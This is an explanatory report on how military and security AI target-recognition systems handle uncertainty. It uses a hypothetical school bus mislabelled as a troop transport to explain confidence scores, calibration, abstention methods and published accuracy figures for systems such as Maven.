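# Do operators understand the uncertainty in AI target recognition?

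## What is the school bus example, and what does it illustrate?

Target recognition software detects objects in sensor data, such as drone video or satellite images, and assigns each object a class, such as "tank" or "truck". Older military documents call it automatic or aided target recognition (ATR or AiTR). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, list identifying and tracking vehicles and people among the military uses of AI. Police and security staff use similar software on camera footage. Any assigned class can be wrong. The chance of error varies from one object to the next, and the person looking at the screen may not know how high it is.

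In April 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published the *Human Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Capabilities Framework*, a guide to testing how well people can work with AI systems. The guide uses two hypothetical examples involving a school bus to illustrate one of the dangers.

In one version of the example, a system identifies a school bus as an enemy troop transport, and the operator does not understand that the system was very uncertain. The other version involves a classifier, the part of a target recognition system that chooses a class from a list. This classifier works on video and always returns its best guess, but the operator believes that it can return "I don't know". The operator therefore wrongly takes its answer as evidence that the picture was clear enough, and authorises fire on a school bus.

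In the troop transport version, the operator lacks a fact about a single identification. The operator in the video version has a wrong mental model, which is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. That is arguably the wider problem, because this operator will misread every weak identification the classifier returns, even when nothing on the screen looks odd.

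CDAO (2024) announced the guide that May as one of four testing frameworks. The other three cover the AI model itself, its integration into larger systems, and performance in realistic operations. A team that tested only the model could find the bus classifier's error rate acceptable and miss the operator's false belief, which is not part of the model. The human systems guide divides the relationship between person and system into 13 concepts, including mental models, and recommends ways to measure most of them.

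### From the sensor to the decision

In this made-up example, a drone films a road and a long vehicle with a row of windows comes into view. The software first performs detection, searching each frame for possible objects and marking the part of the picture that contains each one. The classifier then computes a number between 0 and 1 for the marked part for every class on its list. For this vehicle, it computes 0.40 for "troop transport", 0.35 for "truck" and 0.25 for "bus".

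"Troop transport" has the highest number, so the system reports that class name as the object's label. The 0.40 attached to it is the confidence score. People readily take such a score as the chance that the label is correct, but this is justified only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed rate of correct labels. For example, scores around 0.8 are calibrated if testers find that about 80% of the labels with those scores are correct.

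The system shows a label or acts on it only when the score is above a set threshold. The vehicle appears as a troop transport with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. A later Department of Defense manual, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), states that changing a classifier to recognise more of the real members of a class will generally also increase the false alarms for that class. A low threshold therefore finds more real troop transports than a high one, but it also mislabels more buses as troop transports.

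Testers describe the result with several rates that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that were correct. A useless system can have very high accuracy. The Department of Defense gives the example of a terrorism model that always predicts no attack, which would be right 99.99999% of the time. Recall is the share of real troop transports that the system finds. Predictive value, which engineers call precision, is the chance that an object labelled "troop transport" really is one. Predictive value matters most to someone deciding whether to fire at a labelled vehicle, and it depends partly on the base rate, the share of all vehicles in view that really are troop transports. On a road full of civilian traffic the base rate is low, and even a fairly good classifier can apply the "troop transport" label wrongly more often than correctly.

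Once the score passes the threshold, a two-word label replaces the vehicle's three numbers. Vehicles that scored 0.40 and 0.99 get the same label, so they look the same unless the display adds something to distinguish them.

An operator is anyone who sees the system's output and acts on it or passes it on, including image analysts who never touch a weapon, police, and security staff. Reliance means acting on the output. It is well matched when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability, which requires the operator to have some idea of when the system is likely to be wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, makes this match worse.

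*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows such a sequence through to a strike. The story is fiction, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology in it. Software scores each resident of a town from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. One man scores exactly seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, reads part of it, skips the rest and confirms the classification. The system then generates a report for the unit's command, which quickly signs off and sends a drone. This software scores people, whereas target recognition scores objects in images, but the threshold has the same effect. It puts a man who barely reached seven in the same category as a man who scored ten.

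### Three ways for the label to mislead

Three different faults can lead an operator to fire on a bus while believing the label is reliable. They need separate names because each needs a different fix.

Unreported uncertainty means that the system's scores were low, but the operator did not see or did not understand them. Overconfidence means that the scores are higher than the rate at which the labels are right, so even an operator who reads every score gets no warning. Lost calibration means that the scores matched that rate in testing but do not match it in the conditions of use. The result in the field is usually overconfidence, but testers who checked the scores under the original conditions would have found nothing wrong.

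Invented figures for the bus make the distinction easier to see:

| Fault | Score for "troop transport" | Labels with that score that were right in testing | Labels with that score that are right in use | What reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported uncertainty | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | The label alone |
| Overconfidence | 0.95 | 60% | 60% | The label and 0.95 |
| Lost calibration | 0.95 | 95% | 60% | The label and 0.95 |

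An operator cannot tell overconfidence from lost calibration, because the screen looks the same in both cases. Only someone who compares the scores with what the objects actually were can tell the two apart.

In the troop transport version of the CDAO example, the system was very uncertain, but this was not reported to the person who needed to know. In the video version, the operator also misses the uncertainty, but because of a false belief about how the classifier works. A classifier that always returns its best guess will sometimes return a poor one with a low score, and an operator who expects "I don't know" in such cases will mistake the poor guess for a good one. This false belief would have made no difference if the bus had received a high score, because a classifier that withheld low-scoring answers would have returned the same label.

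A system's confidence scores can also be misleading, which neither version of the example covers. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, reported by the news site Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

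That gap of 65 percentage points shows that the program was overconfident. The change of sensor and angle suggests that the cause was lost calibration, but does not prove it. The article reports that the program performed well in the original conditions, but not whether anyone had compared its scores with its results there. The scores may already have been too high, since a program can be right most of the time and still be overconfident.

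Conditions can change how often labels are right. A March 2026 Air Force Times article on the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon, cited Pentagon figures that Bloomberg had published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These are old figures for a system in active development, and they cover only how often labels were correct. It matters just as much whether the confidence scores fell along with the success rate, because a good display could then have warned operators, whereas scores that stayed high would have given them no warning.

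A better display can therefore fix unreported uncertainty, but neither of the other two faults. When the bus scores 0.40, the system already contains the information the operator needs. A designer can display the score, show that "truck" and "bus" have close scores, or mark the label as doubtful. The operator might still not understand this information, so training would also be needed, especially for the operator in the video version. When the score is a misleading 0.95, the same changes make a false number easier to read. They could even do harm by making a cautious operator less careful.

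Correcting overconfidence is the developers' job. They can compare the system's scores with its results on objects whose identity they know, and adjust the scores to match. Lost calibration requires testing the system in the conditions where it will be used, and checking it again after it enters service, because those conditions change. The Department of Defense uses "drift" to mean performance that degrades as the environment changes, and lists new missions and changes in enemy tactics among the causes. Testers usually look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the data that developers used to build and test the model. This may require the system to record inputs and outputs that no single mission needs, so someone has to request the recording during design.

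### Why the operator's position matters

A scout who identifies a vehicle through binoculars also knows how far away it was, how dusty the air was, and whether the row of windows was clearly visible or partly guessed. People who gather information themselves learn how reliable it is as they do so, and can report "probably a troop transport, but I only had a second". An operator who receives the label "troop transport" from a machine doesn't learn the conditions under which the vehicle was observed, and often has no way to judge how reliable the label is.

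Access to the underlying data helps if the operator can interpret it. In the Airwars story, the analyst receives a machine translation of an intercepted text message. The original is on the screen, but the analyst does not speak the regional dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to rely on the translation. An operator with the drone video of the bus is better off, because most people can recognise a school bus. An operator with only a blurred thermal image or an icon on a map has to rely on the machine's output, as the analyst does.

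Luke Cropsey, who led the Air Force's work on a digital battle network, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the service should keep its uses of AI narrow, because people then still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine. That seems right for absurd errors, such as a warship on a mountain road. It offers much less protection against the error in the CDAO example. An experienced operator expects to find troop transports on a road in a war zone, so intuition gives them no reason to doubt a false one.

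A label also loses context as people pass it on. An analyst who had the video, and perhaps the score, may write "troop transport" in a report, and the commander who reads it has less information than the analyst had. Showing the 0.40 score on the analyst's display doesn't help the commander if the analyst leaves it out of the report.

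## Why would a classifier label a school bus as a troop transport, and can it say it does not know?

The classifier in the drone example had "bus" on its list of classes and still gave "troop transport" the highest score. A classifier whose list contains only military vehicles has no correct label for a school bus. A standard classifier also cannot return "none of these", because it divides a total score of 1 among the classes on its list, whatever the picture contains. Developers can make a classifier withhold doubtful labels, but it will then also withhold some correct ones.

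### From pixels to scores

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness or colour of each pixel. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, programs that pass these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Early layers typically respond to edges, where light meets dark. Later layers combine edges into larger patterns called features, such as circles or rows of rectangles, which may correspond to wheels or windows.

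Developers supply labelled pictures, often many thousands, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its features separate the classes in those pictures. Nobody chooses the features by hand, and the procedure does not check whether a feature belongs to the vehicle. If most of the howitzers in the training pictures stand on sand and most of the trucks on asphalt, sand can become evidence for "howitzer".

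The last layer combines the features into one raw value per class, which engineers call a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the raw values z₁ to zₙ into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

score of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose a classifier knows four classes: carrier (a troop transport), supply truck, tank and howitzer. It receives a picture of a school bus and computes the raw values in the second column of the table below. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with 5 subtracted from every raw value.

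| Class | Raw value | e to that power | Score | Raw value minus 5 | e to that power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.57 | −3.0 | 0.0498 | 0.57 |
| Supply truck | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.26 | −3.8 | 0.0224 | 0.26 |
| Tank | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 | −4.5 | 0.0111 | 0.13 |
| Howitzer | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 | −5.5 | 0.0041 | 0.05 |

"Carrier" scores 0.57 even though no class on the list fits. The subtraction doesn't change the scores, because it divides every power of e by the same number, about 148, which cancels out when the formula divides each power by the total. Softmax depends only on the gaps between raw values, so a gap of 0.8 makes the score for "carrier" 2.2 times the score for "supply truck", whether both raw values are high or low.

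Weak evidence for every class can therefore produce a high score for one of them. With raw values of −3 for "carrier" and −8 for each of the others, "carrier" would score 0.98, even though a much higher raw value, 2.0, scored only 0.57 in the table. An operator who saw only the 0.98 could not tell that the evidence was weak.

Showing operators the raw values would not reliably solve the problem. Training normally corrects the network according to its scores, which don't change when every raw value shifts by the same amount, so training does little to set the overall level of the raw values. Raw values often still hold some information about how unfamiliar a picture is, but they have no natural zero that means "no evidence".

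Developers can also drop the requirement that scores sum to 1 and score each class separately by applying the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) to its raw value z. A raw value of 2.0 then gives a score of 0.88, and subtracting 5 from that value lowers the score to 0.05, so every class can score low at once. Some object detectors work this way. This helps with the bus only if the bus gets low raw values for every class, and training that never included a bus doesn't ensure that.

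### Why "carrier" can come out on top

The simplest cause is that the classifier has no "school bus" class. The National Academies' chapter on Air Force testing, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), says that AI models in service are certain to meet conditions their training data did not represent. It gives the example of a model that mislabels an object because its training images included no objects of that kind, and warns of the consequences if the label informs a targeting decision. Adding a "school bus" class would fix the problem for school buses but not for ambulances, horseboxes or mobile libraries.

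Even if the classifier has a class for school buses, a school bus and a wheeled troop carrier may share most of the features that the sensor can detect. Both are long boxes on wheels with a hot engine at one end. They differ in paint, windows and lettering, which are the first details to disappear with distance. In a satellite image at half a metre per pixel, a 12-metre bus is 24 pixels long and about 5 wide, and a window covers a pixel or two at most. A thermal camera records heat, so the yellow paint doesn't help to identify the bus.

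Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists what a recognition system has to withstand, including changes of pose, moving parts, speckle (grainy noise), objects that hide part of the vehicle, and deliberate jamming. The survey also calls for systems that can cope with new classes and with sensors that use other frequencies or resolutions.

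The surroundings can also mislead a classifier, as with the howitzers on sand. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) studies reliance on the background, gaps in viewing angle and incomplete lists of classes, using two public collections of radar images. A classifier that relies on the background may do well when the test and training pictures come from the same sites, then fail on the same vehicles elsewhere.

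A change in viewing angle, from slanted to nearly vertical, appears to have caused the trouble in the 2021 Air Force test. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, attributes this kind of brittleness to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they can't photograph Chinese or Russian missiles as easily as makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images based on real ones.

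Weather and the condition of the sensor also affect accuracy. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather. Dirt on a sensor can slowly degrade results, and an update to the sensor's software can alter the data enough to affect them too. Interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson described a test with small uncrewed boats in which spray on the lens sometimes stopped the software from tracking a ship.

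### Two older experiments

A neural network can give a very high score to an image that shows no recognizable object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, using a program that imitates evolution. The program fed artificial images to a network, kept the highest-scoring image for each class, altered it at random, and kept the altered version if the score rose. For a network that read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced meaningless images that the network scored at 99.99% as digits.

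A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes was harder to fool with random static. After 20,000 rounds the median score was only about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Regular patterns worked much better, with a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many contained a few elements of the class in question. The "starfish" pattern had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the researchers removed some repeated elements from a pattern, the score often fell a little. They concluded that the networks tended to learn small and middle-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object.

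This fits how softmax works, since a picture can score high as a "carrier" if it has the features that set that class apart from the others on the list, even without the rest of a carrier. The experiment shows that a score near 1 does not prove the object is there, but not how often such errors happen in practice, because the program searched for these images and they do not occur on roads. The photograph network was also an early one that mislabelled 42.6% of ordinary test pictures.

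In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues studied familiar objects, including a school bus, rather than patterns. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects, most of them vehicles, and used them to generate pictures for Inception-v3, a well-known classifier at the time. They put the objects on a plain background because earlier research had found that classifiers could sometimes label a picture correctly from the background alone. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the pictures showing objects from common viewpoints, compared with 77% of ordinary photographs.

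The researchers then turned and moved each object at random, producing three million pictures per object under three levels of lighting. The classifier labeled 3.48% of the school bus pictures correctly. The median for all 30 objects was 3.09%, and for the jeep it was 0.29%. Lighting made little difference. Small changes were sometimes enough to turn a correct label into a wrong one. The smallest tilt that did so was typically about 8 degrees.

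The 3.48% figure greatly overstates how often the classifier would have failed in traffic, because a bus on a road takes up few of the positions tested. Random rotation puts the bus on its roof or its nose as often as on its wheels, and random distance makes it tiny or brings it right up to the camera. The figure is more relevant to a drone, which views vehicles from above, at angles that are rare in the photographs people take.

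The wrong labels also varied widely. Across the 30 objects, the classifier returned 990 of its 1,000 classes, and 797 of those scored above 0.7 at least once. A list of vehicles that resemble a carrier would therefore not have predicted every error.

Alcorn and colleagues also tried to fix the errors by retraining an older network, AlexNet, with misclassified views of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random views of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, however, it was still wrong 89.2% of the time, so learning to recognize one school bus from many angles did not teach it to recognize school buses in general. The team thought that many more 3D models might help, so the result does not rule out training on artificial pictures. It does show why testers need vehicles that developers did not use in training.

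### Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. The often-repeated figures of about 60% for its software and 84% for people are specifically for tanks, according to Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project*. Much of the US military's imagery came from the Middle East, and the software performed worse in Ukraine's snow, cloud and rain. Experts told Bloomberg's reporter, Manson, that searching for a new type of object could lower Maven's figure as far as snow or cloud did.

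The figures don't measure how often the system labels a civilian vehicle as a tank, which is the error that matters most for a bus. A system that correctly identifies 60% of tanks may miss the others or give them another label, but both are errors on actual tanks. The platform also went through more than fifty rounds of improvement in ten months while the US was using it to help Ukraine, Bloomberg reported.

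Earlier claims about Maven's accuracy are harder to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that, a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book on the project, describes an early deployment in Somalia in which more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

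Both figures could be true if they measure different things. Suppose a scene contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong. The published accounts do not define "accuracy" closely enough to show whether this explains the difference. Either way, a single percentage is a poor guide for someone who has to act on a label.

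Some of the trouble in Somalia arose because the software assessed each video frame separately. Manson explained to Hendrix that it might detect an object in one frame but not the next, so its markings flickered on and off. The operators found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. They later started using it again, and during one live operation it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had noticed. A stricter system might have produced fewer false detections but might also have missed that person.

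### Models without a fixed list

Newer models seem to offer a way around the missing class. A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text and can compare a new picture with any words the user supplies. An open-vocabulary detector uses this ability to search an image for whatever the user names. If the developers didn't think of school buses, an operator can add the class in seconds by typing "school bus".

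The model still compares the picture only with the names it receives. If the user types "carrier", "supply truck", "tank" and "howitzer" and the system reports the best match, it will still give a bus one of those four labels. A detector can return nothing when every match is weak, but only if it uses a minimum score.

General-purpose detectors of this type have also done badly on views from above. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five of them on 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 classes. The detectors had learned mainly from ground-level pictures and had no extra training for the task. The best, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false.

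Another detector, Grounding DINO, correctly found 218 of the 86,558 objects when it received all 80 class names at once. Tsourveloudis then gave it only the names of the classes present in each image, about three on average, and it found between 2,650 and 3,409, depending on whether it received the names together or one at a time. That is more than ten times as many, but still under 4% of the objects. The names of absent classes had interfered with detection, and some classes overlapped, such as "vehicle", "small car" and "pickup truck".

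Adding civilian classes to protect buses gives the model a correct label for them, but the longer list may also make it worse at finding everything else. Operators in the field can't shorten the list to what is in the image, because they need to use the system to identify what is there.

The results apply to general-purpose detectors used without adaptation, and they varied widely between the test's image collections. Developers also build open-vocabulary detectors specifically for aerial images. *VK-Det* (2025) describes one that uses RemoteCLIP, a vision-language model for aerial imagery. Such a detector could do considerably better than the five in the test.

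Damage to the picture is a further concern for military use. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts, Nijskens and colleagues tested versions of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, on 18 classes of military vehicle. They covered parts of the pictures with solid blocks or bars, or scattered simulated rain, snow or missing squares across them. CLIP learned mostly from good-quality internet pictures, and the team concluded that training for this task should include partly hidden vehicles.

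### Ways to withhold a label

Developers can add a rule that makes a system abstain, returning "unknown" or no label instead of its best guess when the evidence looks poor. Such rules are far from standard. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) write in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that techniques for handling and reporting uncertainty are "routinely absent from AI systems".

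The easiest rule to apply is a minimum score, the threshold from the drone example. It requires no new model and very little computing, and errors often have low scores. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the typical score was 0.41 for correct labels and 0.21 for wrong ones.

The same two numbers imply that a minimum score of 0.41 would have removed most of the errors for a typical object, but also about half of the correct labels. Errors with high scores would have remained. The bus with raw values of −3 and −8 passes any minimum up to 0.98, and the meaningless patterns of Nguyen and colleagues pass almost any minimum.

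The aerial test gives an idea of how large the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms can be. When Tsourveloudis put "Aerial view of" before each class name, 92.6% of Grounding DINO's detections were correct, but it found only 2.3% of the objects. It made 160 false detections and missed 84,544 objects. At the other extreme, OWLv2 correctly found 21,408 objects but made 47,058 false detections, or 2.2 for each correct one. The difference came from the models and prompts rather than from a raised minimum score, but the trade-off was the same.

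Tsourveloudis suggests that the permissive setting may suit search and rescue, where people can filter out false alarms and missing a survivor is the worse error. The choice is harder for a targeting team, because an analyst who must reject two false detections for every true one needs time to check each one. A strict system saves that time but may leave a missile launcher unmarked.

A low score shows only that the classes on the list scored close together. Another approach measures whether the picture itself is unfamiliar. The network extracts a set of features from every picture, which developers can treat as a position in a space with many dimensions. The system measures the distance between the new picture and the nearest training pictures. If the distance is above a limit, the system marks the picture as an outlier and can withhold the label, however high the score. In principle, this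 deals with the bus that scores 0.98, provided that its features lie far from those of the training vehicles.

In practice, unfamiliar images are not the same as mislabelled ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this method on radar images. It set the limit so that roughly 1% of 10,000 reference images would count as outliers, and the actual share was between 1.0% and 1.7%. It then applied the method to 1,345 images from SAMPLE, a related collection whose range of viewing elevations is only three degrees wider.

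One version of the model marked 45% to 51% of the SAMPLE images as outliers, and another marked 91% to 94%. Yet the models on average classified these images very well. They also did well on measured images from another collection, MSTAR, where one version marked 25% to 30% as outliers. A system that withheld every outlier would have sent hundreds of images to an analyst, many of them correctly labeled. The difference between versions is also a problem, because a team that tuned its limit on one version could not assume the next would behave the same way.

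The opposite error, in which the classifier treats an unfamiliar object as familiar, is more dangerous for a bus. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that AI models could not robustly detect data outside what they had learned. Larwood and colleagues propose a warning when a system reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, but concede that these limits could be difficult to detect. As an alternative, they suggest designing the system for a wider range of conditions than the mission should need. This would extend the limits but would not make them easier to detect.

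Developers can instead run several models and withhold the label when the models disagree. Models trained separately should tend to agree on clear pictures and make different mistakes on poor ones. Results from Alcorn and colleagues bear on this, although their study was not designed to test it. They took pictures that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with scores of at least 0.9 and gave them to two other classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Both were wrong more than 99% of the time, but only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matched Inception-v3's wrong label.

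Requiring Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 to agree would therefore have stopped roughly 70% of these high-scoring errors, which a minimum score of 0.9 would have let through. It would not have made either model better at recognising the objects.

Requiring two models to agree also means losing some correct labels. The same team gave the object detector YOLOv3 pictures that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high scores. YOLOv3 was right for 81% of them across 13 objects, but for only 18 of the 30 school bus pictures. Requiring agreement would therefore have lost about a fifth of the correct labels overall and 40% of those for the bus. Each additional model also needs computing power, which is scarce on a small drone.

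Agreement between models also doesn't prove that a label is right. Nguyen and colleagues produced meaningless images that two separately trained networks both classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Models trained on the same pictures with the same list of classes can share the same gap. If none of them has a class for buses and "carrier" is the nearest match, they may well all label a bus "carrier".

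Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of one. Suppose developers want the set to contain the correct class 90% of the time. They take 1,000 labelled pictures that were not used in training and record the score the classifier gives the correct class in each. They then find the highest cut-off that at least 901 of the 1,000 scores reach. If the cut-off is 0.20, the system returns every class that scores 0.20 or more. For the bus in the table, it returns "carrier" and "supply truck".

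The method mathematically guarantees that, over many pictures, the sets will contain the correct class at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the classifier is. A poor classifier produces larger sets. The guarantee holds only if the new pictures come from the same conditions as the 1,000, so a change of season or sensor can break it. It is also an average over all classes, so the sets might contain the correct class for 97% of tanks but only 60% of a rarer vehicle. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each class if they have enough pictures of every class.

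If the developers aim for 99% and the cut-off drops to 0.04, the system returns all four classes for the bus, and the operator has to identify the vehicle without help. If the team acts only on sets with a single label, it will not act on any real carrier that also looks somewhat like a truck. If the classifier has no class for buses, no cut-off can put the right answer in the set. At a cut-off of 0.20, the system would return only "carrier" for a bus that scores 0.98 for that class.

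## What does a confidence score tell an operator?

When a screen shows "troop transport" with a score of 0.92, the operator needs to know the predictive value, which is the share of "troop transport" labels that are right on the road the drone is watching. The score isn't necessarily the chance that this vehicle is a troop transport, because the classifier computed it from one picture. Nor is the system's accuracy in tests, even if that was 96%, because it is an average over all the test pictures, including thousands of ordinary cars that hardly any classifier would get wrong. With ordinary figures, the predictive value can be 18% even if nothing is wrong with the software.

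### Comparing scores with results

Testers can't check a single score, because a vehicle that scores 0.7 as a troop transport either is one or isn't, and both outcomes are consistent with 0.7. Instead, they run the classifier on many vehicles whose identity they know, group the labels into bins of similar scores, and calculate the share of correct labels in each bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as scores matching the share of correct labels at every value between 0 and 1. Testers use bins because no finite test can cover every value.

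An invented test with 1,000 labels might produce this reliability table:

| Scores in the bin | Number of labels | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

This classifier is overconfident in every bin, and most of all in the top one, where an operator is most likely to act. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of labels:

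ECE = sum over all bins of (labels in the bin / all labels) × |share right − average score|

The weighted average of the gaps is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.11, so the scores are off by 11 percentage points on average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, here 0.14.

ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, and it changes with the choice of bins. Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose 100 "tank" labels and 100 "carrier" labels all score 0.80, and 95 of the tanks but only 65 of the carriers are right. Together 80% are right, so the gap is zero, even though 35% of the "carrier" labels an operator sees are wrong. Testers would find this only with a separate table for each class. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors outside their training conditions,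 warns that calibration errors can vary by class, object size and part of the image.

A score can be calibrated and still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that gives every object the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated. If 20% of vehicles are carriers and every vehicle scores 0.2 for "carrier", the expected calibration error is zero, but the scores don't help the operator tell which vehicles are carriers.

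Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about photographs of food. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 picture conditions. On pictures at reduced resolution it was right 92% of the time, close to its stated confidence, so it looked well calibrated. But on those pictures, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 50% of the time, the same as chance. With the probabilities the model used internally to choose its words, the figure was 95%. Both percentages are based on only about eight wrong answers, but testers still need to know whether scores separate right labels from wrong ones, as well as whether the average score matches accuracy.

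### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct overconfidence after training without touching the network itself. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every raw value by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

score of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

A T above 1 pulls the scores closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Developers choose the T that best fits the scores to the correct answers on labelled pictures not used in training.

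With T = 2, the school bus with raw values of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and −0.5 scores 0.41 for "carrier" instead of 0.57. For the bus with weak evidence for every class, −3 for "carrier" and −8 for the rest, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.80. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the operator still sees the wrong label, "carrier", in both cases.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 how much networks of that time needed this correction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%. A much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.26%. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, the test closest to vehicle recognition, temperature scaling cut another network's ECE from 4.3% to 2.35%.

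The likely reason is that training rewards high scores for correct answers. Once a large network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training result by raising the scores further, but this doesn't make it equally reliable on new pictures. Guo and colleagues saw the error rate on test pictures fall from 29% to 27% during a phase of training when the probabilities got worse. They did not claim to have proved the cause.

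### Scores outside the test conditions

Temperature scaling worked so well partly because the pictures used to choose T came from the same source as the test pictures. Ovadia and colleagues examined what happens when they don't. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each, and compared several methods. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

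| Method | Median ECE on distorted pictures | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average scores of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but a T chosen on clean pictures was not enough for badly distorted ones. Averaging the scores of several networks did best in most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. No method kept its calibration as the distortion grew. On advertising data with some entries replaced at random, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097.

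Ferdous's experiment shows how a correction can make confidence scores less accurate. On clean pictures the food model was right 99% of the time but its confidence was about 0.90, so it was slightly underconfident. The best T was therefore 0.5, which raises high scores. Ferdous then applied the same T to pictures darkened to 15% of their brightness, with added noise. The model was right on only 22% of these, about what guessing would achieve, yet its confidence before correction was still 0.87. The correction raised it to roughly 0.98, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

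The obvious remedy is to choose T again using labelled pictures from the new setting. An armed force entering a new theatre may not have any, because someone must first establish what each vehicle was. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) examines ways to recalibrate without labels. It finds that methods relying on data from the old setting overestimate accuracy in the new one, and proposes estimating accuracy from the new, unlabelled pictures.

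### Scores from object detectors

An object detector reports a box as well as a label, so testers must decide how well the box has to fit before they count the detection as correct. They usually divide the area where the reported box and the correct box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, and require a result of at least 0.5.

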